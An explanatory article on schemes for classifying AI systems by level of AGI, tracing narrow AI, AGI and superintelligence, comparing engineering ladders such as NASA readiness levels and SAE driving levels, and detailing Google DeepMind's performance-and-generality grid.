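# Levels of AGI: classifying AI systems by capability tier

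## Capability levels and the three-step scheme of narrow, general and super intelligence

Levels of AGI are ordered tiers for classifying AI systems by their progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. The best-known schemes come from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People use them to classify new systems or dispute someone else's classification, and forecasters use the tiers as targets. The simplest scheme has three tiers: narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

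The demand for capability levels arose because people treated AGI as a single threshold, which a system has either crossed or not, but never agreed where the threshold was. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) complain in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that this vagueness feeds subjective claims and makes progress hard to follow. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. At the same briefing he had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. One of the experts in Information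 Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* rejected the claim, saying there was no "sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by.

Classifying AI systems by several capability tiers, instead of a single AGI threshold, lets two people agree that a system has reached one tier even if they disagree about the next. Some vagueness remains because each tier needs its own boundary, but a dispute about one boundary no longer prevents agreement about the others.

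### Scores, people and scales

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with one another. Comparing a system with people also requires a human baseline, which is the measured scores of a defined group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose using a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. The system's percentile is its place among those people, so a system at the 99th percentile outscores all but about one in a hundred of them. The percentile depends heavily on who is in the group, since a chess program that beats 99 percent of randomly chosen adults might lose to every grandmaster.

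AI systems rarely perform at the same percentile in every ability. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg described the systems of the time as superhuman in language and knowledge but fragile in visual understanding and continual learning (learning that continues after training ends). A profile that is far above human level in some abilities and far below it in others is usually called jagged.

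Capability tiers form an ordinal scale, which ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but the difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is several times larger than the difference between topaz and corundum. Similarly, an AI system that moves from the second tier to the third may have improved slightly or enormously.

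### Where the three words came from

Different people introduced the terms narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence over about two decades, without designing them as a set. The oldest part of the vocabulary had nothing to do with ability.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, separated "weak" from "strong" AI. Weak AI was the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI was the view that a suitably programmed computer is a mind and literally understands things. Searle attacked strong AI with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits locked in a room with Chinese texts and English rules for matching symbols to symbols. By following the rules, he writes answers that nobody outside could tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, Searle concluded that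 running a program is never enough for understanding. If that is right, a machine could match people on every test ever written and still not be strong AI. Searle's distinction can't be used to rank machines by performance, because in his argument performance doesn't show whether a machine understands.

Later writers kept the term "strong AI" but dropped the question originally attached to it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for machine intelligence beyond the human level and contrasted it with "narrow AI", systems that do one specific job that once required human intelligence. The two terms are not quite opposites, because "strong" describes how good a system is and "narrow" describes how much it covers, and the vocabulary has mixed the two ever since.

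Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor, Cassio Pennachin, were preparing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" (Burnell and colleagues date this to 2001). Goertzel (2011) writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not love the term, but the alternatives were worse. "Strong AI" already had Searle's meaning, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was strong at chess. Years later Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud had used the term "Artificial General Intelligence" in a 1997 paper.

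Early definitions of AGI differed. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain and that people could use in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Goertzel and Pennachin's book went further, requiring AGI to have some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", and to learn to solve problems it had not known about when it was created. Goertzel also had reservations about the word "general", writing that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others, and that a system's generality is distinct from its intelligence.

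The top level, superintelligence, was defined before the term AGI became popular. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with people. The definition left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, so Searle's question plays no part here either. It excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they aren't intellects and do much worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a live conversation.

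Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, presented the three-step scheme to a mass audience in *The AI Revolution* (2015), which sorted AI into three "calibers". Artificial narrow intelligence specialises in one area, like a program that can beat the world chess champion and do nothing else. AGI is as smart as a human across the board. For artificial superintelligence (ASI), Urban used Bostrom's definition and included everything from a machine slightly smarter than a person to one trillions of times smarter. Urban also gave "weak AI" and "strong AI" as other names for the lower two levels, reusing Searle's terms to describe ability.

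The essay spread quickly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI Revolution*, reported that the first part had been shared 22,000 times on social media by the day the second came out. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, covered a talk in which Urban presented the same three categories, and named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans. The Swiss bank UBS wrote in *The evolution of artificial intelligence* that AI has "three phases". The word "phases" implies that the categories follow one another in time, as did Urban's description of a road from narrow AI through AGI to ASI. The claim that systems pass through the categories in that order needs separate evidence.

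### What three rungs leave out

A modern chess engine beats every human alive, but the three-step scheme classes it as narrow, the lowest level, along with a spam filter. A chatbot that attempts contract law, cooking and computer programming but gets a fair number of the answers wrong is too broad to count as narrow and too unreliable to count as general. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that such cases arise because how intelligent a system is and how general it is are independent dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were general even though they could barely put a sentence together.

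People can agree on how chatbots perform on tests and still disagree about where they belong in the three-step scheme. TechTarget's *What is narrow AI (weak AI)?* classifies all modern AI, including chatbots, as narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

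TechTarget's placement looks the harder to defend, because TechTarget defines narrow AI as a system with a dedicated purpose, and it is hard to name one for a program that translates poems and fixes software. One could answer that language models have the single job of predicting the next word. Agüera y Arcas replies that this job is unusual because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, which then serve for other tasks. That is a good argument for breadth, but Urban's second level also requires the machine to be as smart as a person at everything. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire Internet first, which makes efficient learning part of the test.

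### The words in 2026

Developers have not agreed on what AGI means. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that the company has also talked of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", a phrase that makes AGI sound like a product. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said his personal view was that "we're there", but the company did not officially call the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

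*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses AGI for systems at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for systems that outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. This is a higher bar than Bostrom's, because in 1998 he gave organisations as an example of what superintelligence was not, while the 2026 definition requires a superintelligence to outperform them. Agüera y Arcas finds that many people who say AGI now mean ASI, or are asking whether the machine is conscious, which is close to the question Searle raised.

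Shane Legg divides the middle step, general intelligence, into minimal AGI and full AGI, with ASI above both, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. The difference between them is roughly that between an ordinary adult and the best minds in history taken together, and "AGI" without a qualifier could mean either.

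Legg also proposes a test for the lower step. The system must pass a broad suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. The system fails if there is even one ordinary task it can't do. OpenAI's charter definition allows such gaps as long as the system outperforms people at *most* valuable work. But much valuable work is specialist work, so an AI that matched a typical person at everything might pass Legg's test and still not meet the charter's definition.

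### Capability, autonomy and risk

The word "autonomous" in OpenAI's definition points to another source of confusion. AI classification scales use the word "level" for at least three different things.

A capability ladder ranks systems by what they can do, while an autonomy ladder ranks them by how much they do without human direction in a given use. A system can rank high on one and low on the other. A thermostat runs for years without instructions but can do almost nothing, and a hospital might allow a very capable model only to draft letters that a doctor reads and signs. Under the charter's wording, a system that outperformed people at most work but always waited for instructions would fail to qualify as AGI only because it lacked autonomy.

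A risk ladder ranks AI systems by how much harm their abilities could do, and developers use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. Android Authority reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had therefore officially rated the model's risk at a time when it had no official answer about AGI. A system can be dangerous without being general. A program that was very good at breaking into computers but could do nothing else would be on the lowest level of Urban's scheme and still be alarming. Capability scores also leave out a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, which Burnell and colleagues note also affect its behaviour in use.

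### What a rater has to decide

Anyone giving Astra a capability level must first say whether they are rating the bare model or the model together with the software and tools around it. Burnell and colleagues favour rating the whole system, since that is what people use. They concede that, awkwardly, this means the same model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

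A rater must also choose the tasks and the people to compare the system with. Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, told Information Age that it measures only "a very specific part of AGI", and that because the G stands for "general", there will probably never be a single test. A rater who uses several tests needs a rule for combining the scores into one level. For example, a system at the 99th percentile in nine abilities and the 20th in a tenth would rank near the top of the human range by its average of 91, but below the median adult by its minimum of 20.

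The rater also has to decide whether reaching one tier is any evidence that the system can do everything on the tiers below, and how far to trust scores reported by the company selling it. The purpose of the rating affects all of these choices. A regulator deciding on safeguards may care most about the system's most dangerous ability, while an employer considering giving it a whole job would want to know about its weakest.

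## Engineering ladders that AGI levels were modelled on

Engineers had been sorting technology into numbered levels for decades before anyone proposed levels of AGI. They too had to decide what the levels would rank, what evidence each level would require and who would assign them. Their best-known ladders rank how much control people leave to computers, how close a technology is to use, how well organisations manage software projects, and how much of the driving a car does.

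### Ten levels of automation

In the 1970s, no robot could do undersea work alone, and remotely controlled vehicles relied heavily on human operators. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) listed ten ways of dividing a task between the operator and a computer. At level 1 the human makes every decision, and at level 2 the computer offers options. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time. At level 7 it acts and must report afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides to. At level 10 the computer decides everything.

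If the human does nothing, the computer waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Anyone watching the controls can see this difference without knowing whether the computer's choices are good. Because the ladder measures autonomy, a computer that makes terrible choices can be at any level.

A single number also can't show which part of a job the computer has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore proposed, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate levels for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital monitor might do the first two by itself and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

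### Technology readiness levels

NASA's technology readiness levels rank technologies by how far they have come from an idea to proven use. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first version in 1974, and John Mankins described the nine-level version in a 1995 white paper. NASA's systems engineering rules require written evidence for every level.

| Level | What engineers have achieved | Evidence |
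|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles | Peer-reviewed publication of the research |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application | Written description covering feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Proved the concept | Analysis or experiments that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Made a component work in the laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
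| 5 | Made a component work in the relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in the relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the operational environment, such as space | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | Completed the final system and qualified it for flight | Test results that verify predictions |
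| 9 | Flown the final system successfully | Records of the mission's results |

The "relevant environment" reproduces the stresses that matter in use, such as vacuum or radiation. Engineers have to define it at level 4, before they test in it, so they can't choose an easy environment afterwards.

Under NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook*, a whole system takes the level of its least ready part, so a spacecraft with one component at level 2 is itself at level 2. A technology's level can also fall. If engineers move a level 9 instrument into a different spacecraft and environment, it drops to level 5, at least until they have checked whether it still works there.

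The scheme spread well beyond NASA, and its users had problems with it. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015) interviewed employees of seven organisations about readiness levels and identified 15 challenges, including doubts about whether the assessments were valid. Another problem is that components that work separately may not work together. Sauser and colleagues (2006) tried to address this with a "system readiness level", which multiplies the components' readiness levels by scores for how well the components connect and averages the results. Kujawski (2013) criticised the calculation because readiness levels are ordinal, so the results of multiplying or averaging them depend on an arbitrary choice of labels.

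Averaging readiness levels can produce a ranking that depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose project A has two components, at levels 2 and 9, and project B has two components at level 5. A averages 5.5 and B averages 5, so A looks readier. But NASA could just as well have numbered the fifth step 8 and given the sixth to eighth steps values between 8 and 9, leaving 2 and 9 unchanged. A would still average 5.5, but B would average 8 and look readier, though neither project had changed. NASA's rule of rating a system by its least-ready part avoids this problem, because A's weakest component ranks below B's under any numbering that keeps the steps in order.

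### Maturity levels for organisations

The US Department of Defense wanted a way to judge software contractors before hiring them. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which the department funded, responded with the Capability Maturity Model, published in 1991. It has five levels:

1. Initial: success depends on the efforts of individuals.
2. Repeatable: the organisation has basic project management, such as control over requirements and schedules.
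3. Defined: all projects follow a documented standard process.
4. Managed: managers measure the process and the quality of its products.
5. Optimizing: the organisation uses those measurements to keep improving.

Each level above the first has a list of "key process areas". Trained assessors interview staff and inspect documents. An organisation reaches a level only if it satisfies every area on that level and the levels below, so one neglected area can hold back an otherwise excellent company. The model's successor, CMMI, also allowed each process area to be rated separately, much as Parasuraman and his co-authors had split automation into four functions.

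In 1994 the software tester James Bach objected that highly successful companies, including Microsoft, would probably rate at level 1. His complaint is fair if a buyer takes the level as a rating of the software, but the level measures how an organisation works. The model assumes that good processes make good results more predictable, and a brilliant team with chaotic habits is an obvious exception.

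### The driving levels, step by step

Google DeepMind's researchers cite J3016, a standard for driving automation from SAE International, an association of engineers, as a parallel for levels of AGI. SAE first published it in 2014, largely adopting a German research institute's five levels and adding a sixth. The 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, sets out the levels through a series of questions about who does what.

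The first is who controls steering and speed over a sustained period. If the driver controls both, the feature is at Level 0, even if the car can brake by itself in an emergency, because that intervention is only momentary. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both.

The levels also differ in who watches the road and responds to what happens there. Through Level 2, the driver does. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, puts it this way: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". From Level 3 up, the system watches the road and does all the driving while it is switched on.

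Levels 3 and 4 differ in who takes over when something fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it was built for. At Level 3, a person must be ready to respond to an alert. At Level 4, the system must bring the car to a safe stop without help. A Level 3 car can sometimes do this too, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, but it may not be able to on a bridge with no shoulder.

The levels also depend on the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is built to work. Levels 1 to 4 have a limited domain. A Level 5 system must work wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive in its region, though it may stop and wait out a blizzard.

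| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

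SAE International's driving automation levels describe how a person and a system divide the driving, not how well the system drives. SAE gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks where nothing can get in the way. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs much better technology. SAE therefore requires an accurate description of any feature between Levels 1 and 4 to include both its level and its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work.

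Remote control shows how a car's level can depend on who does the driving rather than how skilfully it is done. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, described a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is at Level 3 if someone in a control centre steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, but at Level 4 if the person only sends instructions and the car does the manoeuvre itself, though a passenger might not notice the difference.

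The manufacturer assigns a driving feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A feature designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 on a road it can't handle, and a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still officially the one who should take over. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can have Level 2 motorway assistance and Level 4 valet parking.

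J3016 contains no safety requirements, but regulators can use its levels to say which systems a rule covers and then write the requirements separately. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that China has published its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

### What critics say about the driving levels

Inagaki and Sheridan (2019) criticised Level 3, which lets people stop watching the road but requires them to take over when the car requests it, even though they may not be able to respond in time. Sheridan's older ten-level ladder covers such cases, including a computer that acts unless a human stops it. Wendling answered, in her interview with SAE International, that a Level 3 car must handle everything urgent before it hands over, as German law already requires. That would remove much of the danger,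 but J3016 treats the car's response to an ignored request as a separate, optional safety feature, so two Level 3 cars could respond quite differently to a sleeping occupant.

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a broader objection from Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), who argued that the levels suggest that automation grows in a straight line, that it replaces human tasks one by one and that more of it is better. Stayton and Stilgoe also found that the levels leave out the surroundings and infrastructure that automated cars depend on.

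SAE answers the first part in the standard, which describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal". A nominal scale only names categories, like blood types, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. The standard also rules out fractional levels such as Level 2.5. Wendling told SAE International that the levels are a convention for engineers, and that critics couldn't have these arguments without the vocabulary the levels gave them.

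The critics have the stronger argument. Categories numbered from 0 to 5 look like a ranking, and SAE International's leaflet on the original levels, *Automated Driving*, advertised a "step-wise progression" through them. Kim and colleagues found suppliers advertising "L2+" systems, a label that makes sense only if Level 3 is a step up. Wendling insists that there are "no in-betweens".

How much the levels confuse the public is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92 percent of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car was on the European market. Product names containing words like "pilot" may cause more of the confusion, and the owner's manuals that Kim and colleagues examined for Level 2 systems didn't use the SAE levels. They recommend describing a system's abilities and operating conditions separately from the human's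 responsibilities, but concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

SAE has since rewritten the short descriptions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaces "Partial Driving Automation" with a description of Level 2 that mentions "continual driver supervision". The levels keep their numbers, and it is still tempting to read them as a ranking.

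### An early attempt to rate AI by readiness

Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo applied NASA's nine levels to AI in *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (2021). They noted that technologies such as machine translation and virtual assistants have no single readiness level, because an assistant that handles a few fixed commands may be on sale while one that can discuss anything is still in the laboratory. So they divided each technology into layers of generality and rated each layer separately. Readiness was high for narrow versions and fell as the versions became more general.

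The ratings describe AI before ChatGPT and are now only of historical interest. The method remains more useful because it keeps breadth separate from readiness, whereas the SAE levels combine roles and operating conditions in one number. However, the method measures how close a technology is to dependable use, so a mediocre product on general sale could rank above a brilliant prototype.

### Five tests for a ladder

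The successes and failures of these ladders suggest five questions to ask of any level scheme:

1. Does it rank one quantity? Readiness levels do. The SAE levels change quantity near the top, since Levels 3 and 4 differ in who handles a failure, while Levels 4 and 5 differ in where the system can drive.
2. Can an outsider observe whether something has met the conditions for a level? A mission report can show that an instrument has flown. Nobody can confirm an SAE level from a test drive, because it depends on the designer's intention.
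3. Does each rating state the conditions in which it holds? The operational design domain does this for cars, and NASA's relevant environment does it for spacecraft.
4. Is there a named assessor, preferably one with nothing to gain? The Capability Maturity Model used trained assessors. J3016 names the manufacturer, which sells the car.
5. Is there a procedure for revising the scheme without making old ratings meaningless? SAE International (2016) kept the original level names, numbers and distinctions while clarifying the definitions. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, describe how later editions took in human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance.

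AGI schemes borrowed the most visible parts of these ladders, the short names and numbered steps. Google DeepMind's scheme also separates performance, generality and autonomy, which avoids mixing quantities as J3016 does. But neither DeepMind's levels nor OpenAI's came with a fixed set of tests for each level, an independent assessor or a standing committee to revise them. Both also lack a close equivalent of J3016's operational design domain. For an AI system, this might specify the languages, tools and task lengths for which a rating holds.

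AGI levels differ from J3016 most in that they are meant to rank systems. SAE can answer many critics by saying that Level 4 is different from Level 3, not better. A developer that announces a higher AGI level is claiming that its system is better, so the developer needs the kind of evidence that NASA asks for and SAE does not.

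## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI place an AI system on a grid by how well it does tasks compared with people and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Meredith Ringel Morris, who directs the company's research on how people interact with AI, proposed the grid in November 2023 with seven co-authors, including Shane Legg. In the first version, *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), they guessed that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions of AGI. They presented a revised version, *Position* (2024), at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and updated it again in September 2025.

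### Nine definitions and six principles

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions of AGI, or of something close to it, and drew six principles from their strengths and faults.

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Alan Turing's 1950 test asks whether a person can tell a machine's text from a human's. Morris and colleagues agreed with Turing that a machine's abilities are easier to measure than whether it thinks, but objected that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Searle's strong AI requires a mind, and scientists have no agreed way to detect one. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition compared AI with the human brain, but today's language models perform well without learning the way people do.
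2. Require both generality and performance. Against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who considered the language models of 2023 to be AGI already, Morris and colleagues argued that breadth isn't enough if a model can attempt mathematics but isn't reliably right.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive abilities, but not physical ones. Metacognitive abilities include learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help. Legg and Ben Goertzel had described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan emphasised learning as broad a range of tasks as a human can. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for flexibility and reliability, and proposed five test tasks, one of which was cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues did not make physical skills a requirement, partly because robotics lagged behind other abilities, though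 they allowed that some cognitive skills might turn out to need a body.
4. Rate potential, not deployment. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which seems to require that somebody actually employ the system. Laws or public opposition could keep a capable system out of a job, and this would reveal nothing about its ability. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, also have no clear price.
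5. Test systems on realistic tasks that people value, a property researchers call ecological validity. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues liked the complexity of the task but worried about an AI that pursued only profit. They wanted tests to cover social and artistic value too, even if this meant giving up tests that are easy to score automatically.
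6. Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint. The SAE driving levels were the model here. Morris and colleagues intended each level to come with its own tests, its own list of risks and suitable ways for people to work with the system.

Under the fourth principle, a system can qualify as AGI before anyone lets it work alone, which is also why "Levels of AGI" puts autonomy in a separate table.

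### The grid

The rows of the grid are levels of performance, and the two columns are narrow and general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people to do small online tasks |
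| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson, and leading language models on a few tasks | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, and the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
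| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | None in 2023 |

A general system at Level 5 is called artificial superintelligence (ASI). AlphaFold is a Level 5 narrow system because it predicts protein shapes better than the world's top scientists. An ASI would be that good at a wide range of tasks, and Morris and colleagues suggested that it might also do things no human can do, such as communicating with animals.

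Morris and colleagues placed these examples using published descriptions and their own experience of the systems, without measuring percentiles. They called the placements approximate and wrote that an unambiguous placement would need a standardised set of tests.

### Why ChatGPT was Emerging AGI

ChatGPT and its rivals in September 2023 belonged in the grid's general column because they could attempt almost any task that involved text. Morris and colleagues rated them Competent at short essays and simple programming, which means at least as good as the median adult who has those skills. They rated the chatbots only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

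A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots were Emerging at most tasks, so they were Emerging AGI overall, and their essays did not raise the rating. They would become Competent AGI once they reached the Competent level on a broad enough set of tasks. Morris added in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Levels of AGI* (2024), that they were even Expert at some narrow tasks.

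Language models therefore appear in the grid twice, as Emerging AGI and, for a few tasks, as Competent Narrow AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) confuses the rating for essays with the overall rating when it reports that Morris and colleagues put current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI. The name "Emerging AGI" adds to the confusion because it sounds like a kind of AGI, but Morris and colleagues thought that the next level up, Competent AGI, best matched many earlier ideas of AGI.

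Because a model can perform at different levels on different tasks, "Levels of AGI" recommends that developers list the model's mixture of levels in its model card, the document that describes its abilities and limits. The mixture can matter for safety. The paper's example is a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning, which an overall rating of Emerging would conceal.

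Morris and colleagues updated the paper in 2025 but kept the September 2023 date on their classification of the chatbots, so that classification is now a historical example and can't be used to rate current models.

### Where rival definitions fall

One purpose of the grid was to let different definitions of AGI coexist. Morris and colleagues matched five of the nine to levels:

- Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which language models already met in 2023, corresponds to Emerging AGI.
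- The definitions from Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman correspond to Competent AGI.
- OpenAI's definition corresponds to Virtuoso AGI.

Someone who thinks AGI has arrived may therefore mean Level 1, while someone who denies it may mean Level 4. The grid doesn't establish which level should count as AGI, but it shows that this part of their disagreement is about how to define the term.

The placement of OpenAI's definition is questionable. If outperforming humans at most valuable work means outperforming the typical worker in most jobs, a Competent or Expert system could be enough. The definition requires a 99th-percentile system only if "humans" means nearly everyone who does the job. Morris and colleagues did not argue for this stricter reading, but anyone who uses the grid to interpret OpenAI's statements is relying on it.

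### What Morris and colleagues left open

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark because they thought designing one was too complex for a single paper and should involve people from other organisations and disciplines. Without a benchmark, four questions about the ratings have no answer.

"Levels of AGI" does not settle which tasks should be used to test generality. It suggests covering language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity, and proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers could keep adding new tasks. It also leaves open whether some tasks should be compulsory, so that a system that couldn't learn new skills, for example, would not count as general however well it did on other tasks.

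Google DeepMind's researchers did not fix the share of tasks that a system must pass to reach a level. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people also have gaps in their abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they wrote that a system passing "the majority" of the benchmark could be assumed to have reached the level. They also wrote that a tester can show that a system is *not* an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The 2023 text called for "several" such tasks.

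These rules can conflict. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and a system is Competent at 185 of them but fails 15 that ordinary people manage easily. The system is Competent AGI if the rule requires a majority of tasks, or arguably a "very high percentage", but not if failing several such tasks disqualifies it. Legg's later test for minimal AGI resolves the conflict in favour of the strict rule, because a single failure at an ordinary task is disqualifying. Anyone who announces a level on DeepMind's grid has to say which rule they used.

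The last question is whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. Morris and colleagues thought the answer might depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it makes sense to compare it with a driver who has modern safety technology, because that is the driver it would replace. But with tools allowed, the human baseline rises as the tools improve, and an unchanged system could drop from Expert to Competent.

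Reactions at the time were often friendly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, called the scheme a "helpful lens" in his newsletter, Import AI (2023). The main criticism was that the paper lacked detail. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out that the paper did not specify the tasks, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human skill levels. Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks was "an active area of research" and defended the general approach, saying that people appreciated "a very practical, empirical definition".

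The definition is practical in that it concerns things one could measure, but it may not have been empirical in 2023, when the researchers assigned systems to levels based on their impressions. Two well-informed people could have assessed the same chatbot on different tasks and reached different levels, and the paper gave no way to determine who was right.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that popular tests such as the bar exam can't distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one with flexible abilities. A machine that matches a person's score may not be able to do what that person can. Morris and colleagues had already raised a related concern, that tests designed for people may not be valid for machines. They preferred open-ended, interactive tasks, some of which human judges would have to assess. Such tasks are probably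 closer to real work, but the judges may disagree, which could make the ratings harder to reproduce.

### Who counts as skilled

At Levels 2 through 4, the grid compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for example, it must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. Without this restriction, a program that knew twenty words of Finnish could be rated an Expert, because it would know more of the language than most people.

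Because systems are compared only with skilled adults, the comparison group changes from task to task. A system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults is rated Competent. If every adult has the skill, that system outperforms half of all adults. If only 2 percent have it, the system outperforms the 98 percent who lack it and half of the rest, or 99 percent of all adults.

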